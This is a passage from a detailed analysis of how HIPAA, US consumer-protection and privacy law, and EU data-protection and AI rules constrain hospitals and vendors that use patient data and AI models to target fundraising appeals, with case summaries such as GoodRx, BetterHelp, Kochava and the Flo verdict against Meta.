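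The hospital should still not ask. Ten days after his wife's death, he may be arranging a funeral and in no state to weigh a request. The hospital also knows when to write only because of her medical record, and it could hardly tell him that it chose this week because she had just died. A condolence card is fine on its own, but one that starts a series of fundraising messages is part of the solicitation. The hospital should use the date of death to keep him off its fundraising lists. If he asks where friends can send donations instead of flowers, it should tell him.

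## Checking patient data against HIPAA

HIPAA lets a hospital use only six kinds of information from its patient records for fundraising without the patient's permission. How this limit applies to AI is often unclear, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not discuss predictive models when it explained the changes it made in the current fundraising rule, written in 2013.

### Who has to comply

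HIPAA's privacy rules bind "covered entities". *Definitions*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), lists three kinds: health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and healthcare providers that use electronic transactions such as insurance claims. These include practically every American hospital, but not a cancer charity that doesn't treat patients.

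Protected health information covers identifiable information that a provider creates or receives and that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care. Even a bare list of a hospital's patients counts, because it shows that the hospital treated them.

A company that handles this information on a hospital's behalf is a business associate. The services that can qualify include "data analysis", so HIPAA binds a vendor that scores patients. It also binds subcontractors, including an AI company whose chatbot receives patient records to draft appeals. The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy's *Fundraising Under HIPAA* (2013) advises that the hospital itself must have an agreement with the vendor even if a separate foundation hired it, a requirement that hospitals with such foundations could easily miss.

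A hospital can share the permitted information with its own foundation without such an agreement. HHS has described an "institutionally related foundation" as a charity whose charter explicitly links it to the provider. A charity that funds research into a disease doesn't qualify just because it gives the hospital money.

Staff may also refer patients to fundraisers. The nurse who emailed a fundraiser about Faga, the Inova donor, could share his name, department and doctor, but not the details of his heart condition. But an independent doctor with no formal care arrangement with the hospital would need patients' authorization to give their names to its fundraisers, because the doctor would be helping another organisation raise money.

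### What the fundraising rule allows

The fundraising rule is 45 CFR 164.514(f), in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. It allows a hospital to use six kinds of information without authorization, or to share them with a business associate or its related foundation:

1. Demographic information, including name, contact details, age, gender and date of birth
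2. Dates of care
3. Department of service
4. Treating physician
5. Outcome information
6. Health insurance status

Fundraisers need a signed authorization to use other protected health information. According to the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy, the form should state which organisations will use the information, which medical facts are involved and how the organisations will use them. Patients can withdraw permission, and the hospital can't make treatment depend on whether they give it.

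Hospitals told HHS that it is often impracticable or inappropriate to ask for this permission as people arrive or leave. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to ask later. A frightened patient's signature on a pile of admission forms would be weak evidence that she wanted a fundraiser to know her diagnosis.

Even the six permitted kinds of patient data come with conditions. The hospital must be raising money for its own benefit, so it can't use its patient list to help an unrelated charity. Its privacy notice must tell patients that it may contact them for donations and that they can opt out. It also can't make treatment or payment depend on whether they opt out, though patients may still fear retaliation if they do.

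Every fundraising communication must offer a clear way to opt out with little cost or burden. The Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), which contains HHS's explanation of the current rule, lists a free telephone number, an email address and a prepaid postcard as acceptable methods. Requiring people to write a letter is too much of a burden. The hospital can let people opt out of one campaign or of all fundraising, but it must explain the choice.

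The duty also applies to phone calls, and the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy advises fundraisers to mention the right to opt out in every oral solicitation. The duty may also cover "thank-you" visits like those at Sharp, because HHS defines a fundraising communication by its purpose. If a visit is meant to prepare the patient for a request, the hospital should assume that the duty applies and tell her how to opt out, which would also make the purpose of the visit obvious to her.

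Hospitals complained that they couldn't honour every opt-out, because people move house, change their names or opt out after a mailing list has gone to the printer. HHS replaced the old duty to make "reasonable efforts" with a flat ban on contacting people who had opted out. An opt-out never expires by itself, and a later donation doesn't cancel it.

An AI fundraising agent needs to follow HIPAA's opt-out rules across every channel. If a patient texts to opt out of all fundraising, the agent must also stop its emails, calls and robot-written notes. It should check the opt-out list immediately before sending anything, and it can't treat a new gift as permission to start again.

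Finally, the hospital must use only the minimum information necessary. The eCFR requires the hospital to decide which staff need which kinds of information, and to set limits for disclosures it makes regularly. It can't use a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. A vendor might argue that every field is necessary because each slightly improves its predictions. HHS hasn't defined how much improvement is enough, so a buyer should ask for results with and without each field and reject fields that add little.

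Stanford University's *Fundraising Privacy Guidelines* offers a useful way to enforce this. The hospital's privacy office must approve any new data report for fundraisers, and fundraisers may not open medical records for fundraising. A similar approval rule would keep a vendor from adding a field to a nightly data feed unnoticed.

### How the list grew in 2013

HHS's original privacy rule, published in 2000, allowed fundraisers to use only demographic information and dates of care, though HHS counted insurance status as demographic. Fundraisers particularly wanted to know which department had treated a patient. Health Information Compliance Alert's *Health Care Philanthropy* describes them pressing the Bush administration to change the rule so they would not lose this information.

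The restriction was meant to protect patients' privacy, but it also made it harder to spare some of them unwelcome letters. According to the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy, hospitals had commonly left psychiatric and addiction patients out of their appeals. The original rule didn't let hospitals use the department where a patient was treated to do this without authorization.

In 2004 an advisory committee, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, recommended a compromise. It would let fundraisers use the name of the broad department that treated a patient, such as surgery or oncology, but not a narrower department, the diagnosis or the treating doctor's name. Privacy notices would tell patients about this use, and patients could refuse it.

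The HITECH Act of 2009 required HHS to strengthen patients' right to opt out of fundraising messages. HHS also asked whether fundraisers should have access to more patient information, and the vast majority of those who commented on the question said they should. Some wanted access to diagnoses and Social Security numbers.

The final rule, published in January 2013, added department, treating physician and outcome to the patient data that can be used for fundraising. HHS went further than its committee by allowing the doctor's name, and it did not require the fundraising statement in privacy notices to mention departments. HHS also declined to require patients' advance consent or a chance to opt out before the first appeal. Every commenter had opposed the early opt-out, but the comments came mostly from organisations that would have had to provide it.

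HHS expanded the list of patient data that hospitals may use for fundraising partly so that they could avoid inappropriate requests, but the same change lets a hospital write to its cancer patients first.

### What "department" and "outcome" mean

The rule does not define "department of service", but the Federal Register gives cardiology, oncology and pediatrics as examples of a general department. Names like "breast cancer clinic" or "heart transplant unit" would be much riskier, because they almost amount to a diagnosis. Stanford hospital's privacy office defines the general departments there. A hospital using a scoring model could do the same and replace detailed clinic names with broad ones before the vendor receives them.

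Outcome information includes a patient's death or any "sub-optimal" result of treatment. HHS wrote that it intended hospitals to use this information to "screen and eliminate" people from solicitations. A business associate or foundation should receive it only if that organisation does the screening.

The regulation lists "outcome information" without saying that it may be used only to exclude patients. A vendor could therefore argue that it may use good results to choose whom to approach. But HHS, which enforces the rule, has clearly stated that it intended this limit. The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy reads the rule the same way, as does USC in an advisory that also appears on the AAMC's website. A hospital that used outcomes to find donors would have a poor defence if HHS investigated.

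The safest design keeps outcomes out of the model and uses them only to remove names from the list. If the model received outcomes as an input, it might rank patients higher because they had recovered well, or give bereaved families high scores if such families had donated in the past. The fundraisers' association suggests giving vendors a list of names not to contact, with no explanation, so that the medical reason stays inside the hospital.

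Using a wife's death to time a memorial appeal to her husband would go directly against HHS's stated purpose. HIPAA protects her information for 50 years after her death. The association's lawyers treat relatives' contact details, collected during care, as demographic information that fundraisers may use. Even if they are right, that would let the hospital use his address but not the fact that she has died.

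### A field-by-field check

This table applies the rule to fields that a donor model might use. It assumes that the patient has not signed an authorization and that the hospital has met the other conditions.

| Field | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Allowed | The rule lists it, but HHS's examples are general departments such as cardiology. |
| Length of stay | Allowed | The hospital can calculate it from the dates of care. HHS has not addressed it directly. |
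| Diagnosis | Needs authorization | It is not on the list, and HHS did not add it when commenters asked. |
| Clinical notes | Needs authorization | They contain diagnoses, treatments and other details that are not on the list. |
| Survey answers about care | Needs authorization | They are identifiable information about care, and none of the six categories clearly covers them. |
| Amounts billed | Needs authorization | Payment information is protected. Insurance status covers whether a patient has insurance, not the size of the bill. |
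| Bought wealth data | Allowed | It comes from outside the patient's record. The hospital may send a vendor only permitted patient information for matching. |
| Inferred emotional state | Unsettled | An inference from notes needs authorization. HHS has not addressed one made only from permitted fields. |

Several of these answers depend on where the information came from. If the fundraising office sends out a form asking which causes people care about, the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy thinks the office can use the responses. The same reasoning doesn't cover a survey about pain after surgery, even if the same patient fills in both forms.

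HIPAA can also cover purchased data. A data broker's label such as "likely depression" is health information, unlike a property record. A hospital that buys the label and attaches it to a named person has received identifiable health information, which fits the definition of protected health information. Whether HIPAA applies is less certain if a legally separate foundation buys the label and never shares it with the hospital.

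GOBEL's patent covers survey answers and the amount a hospital received for a patient's care, both of which need authorization on this reading. A buyer would need to check whether the product uses them. The billing weights that PhilanthroPy's code can add up raise the same problem, because hospitals assign them according to a patient's diagnosis and treatment. A vendor's description of a product as "HIPAA-safe" has no legal status.

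Using insurance type is easier to defend. The association's lawyers interpret "insurance status" to include the type of insurance, and suggest using it to avoid asking Medicaid patients for money. But a model could also use private insurance as a sign of wealth, and the rule does not clearly forbid that.

Conversations with AI agents are harder to classify. If a donor tells a hospital's agent that her cancer has returned, the association's guide suggests that HIPAA no longer protects what she chose to share, although it advises asking permission before using the information. This reading seems too lax, because protected health information includes information that a provider receives, even in conversation. The agent should respond to her message by no longer asking for money, and the hospital should not use what she said in a donor score.

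### May a model read fields that fundraisers can't see?

A vendor may propose that its model read diagnoses and notes inside the hospital's computer system and show fundraisers only a number. This seems to protect patients' privacy, because no fundraiser would learn that a patient had cancer.

The regulation defines "use" to include the "examination, or analysis" of information within the organisation that holds it, with no exception for analysis by software. This makes the proposal hard to defend. If the hospital runs a named patient's diagnosis through a model to decide whether to ask her for money, it is using her diagnosis for fundraising.

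HIPAA treats fundraising as part of "health care operations", for which hospitals can use much of a patient's record without permission. But the fundraising rule would have little purpose if that general permission overrode its six-item list. Hiding the diagnosis is good security because it limits how many people see it, but it doesn't make the use lawful. HHS does not appear to have issued guidance on this exact arrangement, so a hospital that wants to try it should ask patients for authorization.

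A developer can train a model on diagnoses if the hospital first removes everything that could identify patients, because HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified data. But using the model to score a named patient requires her diagnosis as an input, so HIPAA's restrictions apply again.

A hospital has a much stronger case for reading a forbidden field if it uses the field only to exclude people from appeals. Suppose a nurse's note shows that a man is suicidal. The hospital could argue that removing him from a mailing list protects him and isn't fundraising. On a stricter view, choosing who receives an appeal is part of fundraising, even when the choice is to exclude someone, and the six-item list gives no general permission to use notes for this.

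HHS's explanation of the 2013 rule doesn't resolve the disagreement. A cautious hospital can avoid much of the problem by first using information HIPAA permits. It could exclude everyone in psychiatry or everyone with a recent hospital stay without software reading any notes. If clinical staff still need to protect a particular patient, they can ask for a "do not contact" mark with no reason attached.

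### Does the score reveal the diagnosis?

A score attached to a named patient is probably protected health information itself, because the hospital or its vendor created it, it identifies the patient, and it is based on the patient's care. But a "gratitude score" is not one of the six kinds of information that HIPAA lets hospitals use for fundraising without the patient's authorization.

HIPAA can be read to let fundraisers see a score made entirely from permitted fields, because the score only summarizes those fields. It can also be read to treat the score as new information about the patient that needs its own permission. The first reading seems better, since fundraisers could lawfully look at the fields anyway. HHS has not clearly adopted either reading.

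The first reading does not hold if the model also uses a diagnosis. In a hypothetical cardiology department with 1,000 patients, 100 have heart failure. A model that uses diagnoses gives high scores to 60 of those 100 patients and to 40 of the other 900. Sixty percent of the high scorers then have heart failure, compared with 10 percent of the department. Anyone who knows this pattern can infer more about a patient's diagnosis from the score than from the department alone.

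A score based only on permitted fields can also reveal illness, but HIPAA allows a surprising amount of this. The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy considers it acceptable to write to former oncology patients about a new cancer centre, but not to begin a letter "As a breast cancer survivor" without authorization. A hospital might send both letters to the same woman because she had cancer, but it relies on the name of a department for the first and on her diagnosis for the second.

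Fundraisers may also select a particular surgeon's patients but may not mention the operation, even if the surgeon performs only one kind. HIPAA's list is therefore only a legal minimum, and a hospital can set a stricter limit on how much its scores reveal.

### May a vendor train its own product on patient data?

A vendor may want to train its model on one hospital's patient data and sell the improved version to others. A business associate can use protected health information only as its contract and the law allow. The model contract in the fundraisers' association's guide contains an optional clause that bars a hospital from asking its vendor to do anything the hospital couldn't lawfully do itself.

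HIPAA recognises "data aggregation", in which a business associate combines information from several covered entities to analyse their operations. Fundraising is one of those operations, so a vendor could argue that pooling data for a shared model helps every hospital that contributes. Some contracts also allow a vendor to use information for its own "management and administration", which the vendor might stretch to include improving its product.

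The fundraising rule allows a hospital to use patient information only to raise money "for its own benefit". If a vendor trains a model on patients in Ohio and sells it to a hospital in Texas, it is using the Ohio patients' records to raise money for the Texas hospital and make a profit for itself. The vendor's argument that this is allowed is plausible for a comparison shared among participating hospitals, but weak for a product sold to new customers. HHS has not settled which uses are allowed.

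The clearest way around HIPAA's restrictions is to remove patients' identities from the data. The eCFR describes two methods. A qualified expert can determine, and document, that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most details of location and every part of a date except the year, provided it doesn't know that the remaining data could identify a patient.

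The second method makes it harder for models to predict when to ask. If the data show only that a patient left hospital and gave money in 2025, the model can't learn whether she gave after ten days or ten months. The hospital could calculate the interval before deleting the dates, but it should have an expert check that the interval doesn't make patients identifiable.

Another possibility is a "limited data set", which leaves out names, street addresses and other direct identifiers but can include full dates. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact the people in it, so a vendor could study timing but couldn't turn the data into a mailing list. HIPAA allows such data sets only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and a vendor would have to explain which of these covers building a commercial product.

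The rules also leave open what happens to a trained model when the contract ends. One version of the association's template contract requires the vendor to return or destroy patient information it still holds "in any form". A simple scoring formula may contain nothing about any individual, but a language model trained on nurses' notes might be able to reproduce parts of them. The hospital could then reasonably argue that the vendor still has patient information. It is better to agree in the contract whether the vendor may train on the data, who may use the resulting model, and whether the vendor must delete it. The hospital should also ask for the vendor's agreements with its subcontractors, since a subcontractor may train the model.

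### Stricter rules for substance-use records

Federal rules known as Part 2 give extra protection to records from federally assisted programmes that treat alcohol or drug addiction. HHS revised the rules in 2024, and organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026. According to an HHS fact sheet, the changes include a new right for patients to opt out of fundraising.

If an addiction treatment programme intends to fundraise with patient records, the eCFR now requires it to state in its privacy notice that it may do so only after giving the patient a "clear and conspicuous" chance to refuse. In 2013, HHS decided not to require this chance before the first appeal to ordinary hospital patients.

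Under the eCFR's *Consent requirements*, the patient's written consent must also state the right to refuse fundraising communications if the programme intends to use records for its own fundraising. The programme must get consent for any counselling notes that a clinician keeps separately, and can't combine it with consent for other records.

A patient may lose her right to refuse fundraising appeals beforehand when her records move from a treatment programme to a general hospital. She can now sign a single consent covering all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. A hospital that receives her records under this consent can use and share them largely as HIPAA permits, and HIPAA counts fundraising as an operation. The hospital might therefore claim that it needs to offer an opt-out only with its first appeal. The patient could answer that her right to refuse beforehand would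 mean little if it ended when her records were transferred. The regulations place the duty to offer this choice on the treatment programme, and it is unclear whether the hospital must offer it too.

The hospital may not know that its model is using addiction treatment records. HHS does not require organisations to keep them separate from other medical records, so the treatment could appear in an ordinary data feed as a visit date and a department. The simplest solution is to exclude these patients from donor models, but the hospital needs a reliable way to identify them before it turns on a nightly feed.

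On 16 February 2026, HHS began accepting complaints and breach reports about these records under the first civil enforcement programme for them, which carries the same penalties as HIPAA. Thomson Reuters' *HHS Issues Updated Model Notices of Privacy Practices* (2026) reports that HHS also updated its model notices to help organisations comply. The law firm Reed Smith's *Two breach reports to OCR for same data breach* notes that the rules also apply to programmes' vendors and other lawful holders of the records, so a hospital can't assume that only the clinic is responsible.

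### Little sign of enforcement over fundraising

HHS can investigate and fine a hospital that ignores opt-outs or uses a diagnosis without authorization. But no published HHS settlement or penalty appears to be based on the fundraising rule.

Recent cases concern security instead. Three days after the new programme for substance-use records began, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with Top of the World Ranch Treatment Center over HIPAA's Security Rule, which protects electronic records. In March it settled an investigation of MMG Fusion over a breach that affected 15 million people.

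The absence of cases does not mean that hospitals always follow the fundraising rule. A patient can complain if letters keep arriving after she has opted out, but she is unlikely to know that software used her diagnosis to choose the date of the first one. No data was stolen, and the letter may look the same as everyone else's. Without cases, hospitals also have no decisions that would settle the questions about models. A vendor's assurance that nobody has got into trouble is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

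### What HIPAA does not reach

Many ways of finding people in crisis involve no covered entity. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a grief app that someone downloads for herself, although it does cover an app that keeps health records for a hospital. The law generally doesn't cover the data brokers who offered Kim lists of people with depression, or the companies that tracked phones near clinics. A chatbot company isn't covered merely because a user mentions her chemotherapy.

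Obituaries also fall outside HIPAA. A fundraiser who reads in the newspaper that a man has died can write to his widow without using protected health information. According to the Federal Register, HIPAA's notice and opt-out duties apply only when a hospital uses such information to target an appeal, so they don't apply to a mailing sent to everyone in a public directory. But if the fundraiser checks the obituaries against the hospital's patient list, the hospital is using protected health information.

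HIPAA also sets no minimum wait between care and a fundraising appeal. The dates of care are among the six permitted kinds of information, so a hospital may use a patient's discharge date to send a letter the next day. It may even approach people who are still in hospital. The Association for Healthcare Philanthropy advises that fundraisers can receive names and dates from the daily list of inpatients and use them to plan visits. HIPAA would not prohibit a visit to a mother whose baby is in intensive care, provided the privacy notice is in order and the fundraiser explains how to opt out.

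## Checking the approach against other privacy, consumer and AI law

No single American law covers the cases that HIPAA doesn't. A charity that buys a list of grieving people, or a company that advertises to people with heart disease, has to check consumer-protection law, wiretapping law and a growing number of state privacy laws, some of which don't apply to non-profits. European and British data-protection law covers both charities and companies, and the EU also bans some uses of AI that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

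### Broken promises about health data

In August 2019, GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, compiled lists of users who had bought medicines for conditions such as heart disease and high blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook, which matched these to profiles so that GoodRx could show the users health adverts. GoodRx had promised never to share health information with advertisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, took action against the company in 2023.

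GoodRx had also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA. But HIPAA didn't cover the company, according to the Justice Department's *Digital Healthcare Platform Ordered to Pay Civil Penalties and Take Corrective Action*. GoodRx agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and a permanent ban on disclosing health information for advertising. The penalty came to about three cents for each of the more than 55 million people who had used its website or apps since 2017.

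To find new clients, the online counselling service BetterHelp gave Facebook its existing clients' email addresses, revealed that they had been in therapy before, and told Facebook to show its adverts to similar people. According to the FTC, this helped bring in tens of thousands of paying users and millions of dollars. People had told BetterHelp about depression and suicidal thoughts in a sign-up questionnaire, after the company promised to keep such information private. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that people seeking this kind of help "do so in a moment of vulnerability".

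BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds. The FTC's final order bans it from sharing health data for advertising, and from sharing personal information to advertise to people who had already visited its website or app. The second ban protects someone who looked for a counsellor while in distress but decided not to sign up.

Levine's remark went further than the case did. The FTC accused both companies of breaking promises and sharing data without permission, which would have been wrong even if every user had been calm and well. A company that explained its plans and obtained express consent could probably have shown similar adverts. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive, if they cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It could try using this power against an advertiser that deliberately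 times its adverts to reach people in illness, grief or crisis, but neither case tested that argument.

A hospital foundation can easily copy BetterHelp's method by uploading a list of cancer patients who became donors and asking a platform to find similar people. The foundation wouldn't type the word "cancer", but the platform would know where the list came from, and the people it found might well have cancer too.

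### Lists built from the places people visit

The FTC's location-data cases are closer to the problem of selecting people because they are ill. X-Mode, a data broker, collected phone locations through other companies' apps. According to the FTC, one contract had it supply a clinical research company with an audience of people in the Columbus, Ohio, area who had visited certain medical offices and then a pharmacy or infusion centre. Healthcare Dive reported that the offices specialised in cardiology, endocrinology or gastroenterology. A visit to a cardiologist might be a routine check, but a later visit to an infusion centre suggests that treatment has begun. The same sequence would help a fundraiser find new patients.

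The data broker Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC alleged that the company sold lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions. Another broker, Mobilewalla, allegedly helped clients target pregnant women, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

The FTC ordered X-Mode and Gravy to stop selling sensitive location data, with some exceptions, and to delete what they had already collected unless they had consent or made it harmless. They also had to delete products built from that data. This matters for machine learning because a broker that deleted its location records but kept the audiences built from them would still have most of what its customers wanted. The FTC finalized the Gravy order in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0 (FTC, 2025).

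The FTC had more trouble with Kochava, a broker it sued in August 2022. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 because the agency hadn't shown that the sales created a "significant risk" of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The FTC rewrote its complaint, and the two sides settled in May 2026. Their proposed order allows Kochava to sell or share sensitive location data only with a person's express consent and only to provide a service the person asked for. The company can't bury the request for consent in a privacy policy. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the order also addresses consent obtained through an interface designed to undermine people's choices.

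The FTC noted when it announced the settlement that such an order has the force of law only once a judge signs it. Even then, it binds only Kochava and its subsidiary, though other brokers have reason to expect similar treatment. A foundation that buys data should therefore ask the seller for evidence that people agreed to this use, of the kind Kochava will have to collect from its own suppliers.

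The settlements with X-Mode, Gravy and Kochava centre on bans and deletion instead of large payments. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It could fine GoodRx because it alleged that the company broke a separate rule, which requires certain health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when the apps disclose their data without permission. But a company that breaks a final order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

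### The verdict against Meta

New users of Flo, a period-tracking app, had to answer a short survey. It first asked how Flo could help, and the answers included "I want to get pregnant" and, in later versions, "I'm pregnant". Facebook software that Flo had built into the app sent information about users' periods and pregnancies to Meta, although Flo had told users that it would keep such information confidential.

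On 1 August 2025, a jury unanimously found that Meta had broken the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which forbids eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without consent. In the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to overturn the verdict.

The users had also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality law, but it helped these women less than the law against eavesdropping did. Donato saw "an insurmountable problem" with the confidentiality claim, because the evidence didn't fit the law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on it.

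Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry agreed to settlements totalling $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Donato said in late October 2026 that he would give the settlements final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Meta could owe far more. The users asked for $5,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025), and their lawyer estimated that there might be 1.6 million claimants, which would bring the total to $8 billion. Grande's *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* reported in September 2025 that Meta disputed the evidence for the size of the group and was preparing to appeal.

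The verdict should worry companies that supply AI tools, because Meta lost over software in another company's app. A developer whose chatbot is used by a hospital's patients could face a similar claim in California if it keeps their messages and uses them to improve its own products. The developer would probably argue that patients had agreed to a privacy notice. Flo's users had also seen a privacy notice, but it promised confidentiality.

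### Trackers on hospital websites

A tracking pixel is code on a web page that sends information about what visitors do there to another company, such as Meta. On a hospital's website, this might include the fact that someone booked an appointment with an oncologist. The hospital can use the information to measure how well its advertising works or to show adverts to the same people later, including appeals for donations.

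Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, paid $18 million in 2022 to settle a case about website trackers. Hundreds of similar federal lawsuits followed within a year, and a proposed class action against Meta named 664 healthcare organisations that used its pixel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuits, HHS Pressure Drive Drop in Pixel Use on Health Sites*. HHS warned hospitals in December 2022 that HIPAA could cover data from trackers. In June 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the part of that guidance about people who visit a hospital's public web pages without logging in.

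The lawsuits continued anyway, because many of them rely on other laws. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay up to $47.5 million over trackers on its websites, patient portals and apps, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Kaiser Permanente Agrees to Pay Up to $47.5 Million*. The settlement covers as many as 13 million members. ConsumerAffairs' *Kaiser Permanente agrees to $46M data privacy settlement* put the likely payment at $20 to $40 per valid claimant, an amount that is possible only because most eligible people don't file claims.

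Hospitals have won some of these cases. Houston Methodist defeated a federal wiretapping claim in September 2025 because the court found that it hadn't used Meta's pixel with the intention of violating HIPAA. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Hospital Cleared of Wiretap Liability Over Meta Pixel* (2025) reports that two advertising agencies had told the hospital the pixel was safe. Intention mattered because federal law usually lets one party to a conversation, in this case the hospital, agree to the recording, but not if that party's purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

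California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its being recorded, which makes it a riskier place to use trackers. Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a state appeal court allowed patients to pursue a class action against Adventist Health, whose websites allegedly sent their information to outside companies without consent. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that in November a federal judge in California certified four classes in a case against Meta over trackers on healthcare providers' sites. These decisions let many people bring their claims together, which makes a settlement more likely, but they don't settle who wins.

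A hospital's fundraising office might never have seen the contract for the hospital's tracking pixel, but it should find out which web pages carry one before it advertises online. An appeal to "people who visited our website" may be targeting people who looked up chemotherapy.

### Washington's law and the exemptions for non-profits

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. The Act includes health information that an organisation infers from other data, including with machine learning. If a shop infers that a woman is pregnant from her purchases of lotion and vitamins, that inference is health data even though the purchase records were not.

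An organisation needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond a service that the person requested, and separate consent to share it. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year. People can sue over violations under the state's consumer-protection law.

The Act also restricts geofencing, which Copley used to send adverts to women near clinics. It bans anyone from setting up a virtual boundary within 2,000 feet of a place that provides in-person healthcare to track people seeking care, collect their health data, or send them messages or adverts about their health data or healthcare. A charity that used a boundary around a cancer centre to find possible donors would probably break the ban on tracking, even if its adverts never mentioned cancer.

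The Act covers bereavement less clearly. A widow's grief counselling is plainly a health matter, but the fact that her husband has died doesn't by itself describe her physical or mental health. A broker that learned of the death from an obituary would have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply.

A non-profit also needs to know which laws apply to it at all.

| US law | Does it cover non-profits? |
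|---|---|
| FTC Act | Mostly not. It covers companies that operate for their own or their members' profit. |
| FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule | Yes, if they run a health app or similar record outside HIPAA. |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Generally not. |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Yes. |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Yes, but it exempts patient information that HIPAA protects. |
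| General privacy laws in Colorado, New Jersey and Oregon | Yes, if they handle enough people's data. |

The exemptions lead to odd results. California's attorney general obtained $1.55 million from Healthline, a publisher of health articles, over its tracking and advertising, according to Baker Donelson's *California AG Secures Landmark Privacy Settlement Over Tracking*. The case relied on the California Consumer Privacy Act, so the state could not normally have brought it against a non-profit for the same conduct. The FTC could also act against a company that sells a donor-scoring model, but usually not against the charity that uses it. A vendor that asks its non-profit customers to take responsibility for compliance may therefore face more legal risk than they do.

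### Whether the EU's AI ban covers illness and grief

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to fine organisations since August 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article applies to those who sell a system and those who use it, and it can apply to an American vendor whose system produces results for use in the EU.

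Article 5(1)(b) looks like the more relevant of the two bans on exploiting or manipulating people. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Illness isn't on that list, but some ill people have a disability. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans use a definition of disability that requires a long-term impairment. In employment cases, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that an illness can be a disability if it limits someone for a long time. The lasting effects of a stroke would probably qualify, but a kidney stone would not. Someone three weeks into recovery from heart surgery could also fall outside the ban because he is expected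 to get better, even though he may be in no condition to weigh a request.

The case for including grief is even weaker. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific social or economic situation. But the Commission excluded, in principle, experiences that can happen to anyone regardless of their social or economic position, and gave loneliness and "grievances" as examples. "Grievances" is an odd example, and the Commission may have meant "grief". Either way, bereavement seems to be excluded, because both rich and poor people lose spouses.

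This distinction is strange, because a widow is no better able to judge a request just because many other people are widowed. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could decide that losing a partner's income, or becoming a single parent, puts a bereaved person in a specific economic situation. Even so, an adviser should not count on the ban to protect grieving people who are financially secure.

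The Commission pointed to Article 5(1)(a) as an alternative for such cases. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether or not the person belongs to a vulnerable group. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Secretly choosing the day a widow is least able to refuse could be a manipulative technique. It is similar to the examples of the depressed patient and the carefully timed advert in Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation.

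A regulator would have to show that the software impaired people's decisions, perhaps with evidence that donors later regretted their gifts or hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. Most programmes don't collect such evidence. An uplift model might show that writing in the second week brings in more gifts, but that wouldn't be enough, because any successful appeal changes what some people do. The Act's preamble accepts that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

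Significant harm is probably the hardest part to prove. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines its significance depends partly on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is software that aims adverts for predatory loans at poor people who desperately need money. A single €30 donation is much less serious. A monthly payment that a widow can't afford, or a series of requests that take much of her savings, would be a stronger case, because small harms can add up. Both bans cover systems that cause such harm even if the organisation didn't intend it.

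### Other EU rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) will probably stop more of these approaches than the AI Act will. It forbids organisations, including charities, to use data about a person's health unless an exception applies, and for fundraising the realistic exception is explicit consent. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the details people enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines don't need a prescription. By that reasoning, a list of people who visited an oncology department is certainly health data. The HIPAA fundraising rule lets an American hospital use the name of the department that treated a patient without asking the patient, whereas a European hospital would need the patient's explicit consent to put it in a donor model.

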